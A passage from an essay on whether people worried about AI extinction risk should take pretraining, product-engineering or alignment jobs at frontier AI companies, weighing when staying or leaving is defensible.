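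That can happen, since a public warning takes very little time. Hubinger and Marks each supported Coxon in a few paragraphs, and their posts probably did more to make his warning credible than another resignation would have. But repeating a public warning usually achieves less, and the pretraining continues every day.

### How the answer differs between jobs

A pretraining researcher who believes AI poses a substantial risk of extinction should refuse such a job by default. The work directly makes models more capable, and learning useful skills is a weak justification for a senior researcher who already has them. A junior researcher has a better case, especially if they have set a date to move to an evaluator or a government institute. Someone already in the job could reasonably stay a few months to organise colleagues around a demand, or to speak publicly while still employed. If they stay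 longer to carry out a plan, they should be able to say what it has achieved so far.

A product engineer usually does less to bring powerful AI closer, but also has weaker reasons to be at a frontier company. The engineer rarely gets a chance to influence how the company trains its models, and could use the same skills at a hospital software firm or an ordinary technology company, so the world loses very little if they leave. Whether staying is defensible also depends on the product. An engineer could defend staying to build a way for ChatGPT to refer suicidal users to a counsellor. Designing advertising around users' private worries would be hard to defend even if AI posed no risk of extinction.

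An alignment researcher has the best case for taking the job if the project needs something only the company has and addresses a problem the company would otherwise neglect. Before joining, the researcher should ask whether the company will let them publish bad news and say publicly what their research doesn't solve. If they could do the same work at METR, the company would have to offer much more than a higher salary. Computing power makes a good red line for leaving because it is easy to measure. A researcher whose team was supposed to get a fifth of the company's computing power but receives a small fraction of that will know within months, before most of their stock has vested.
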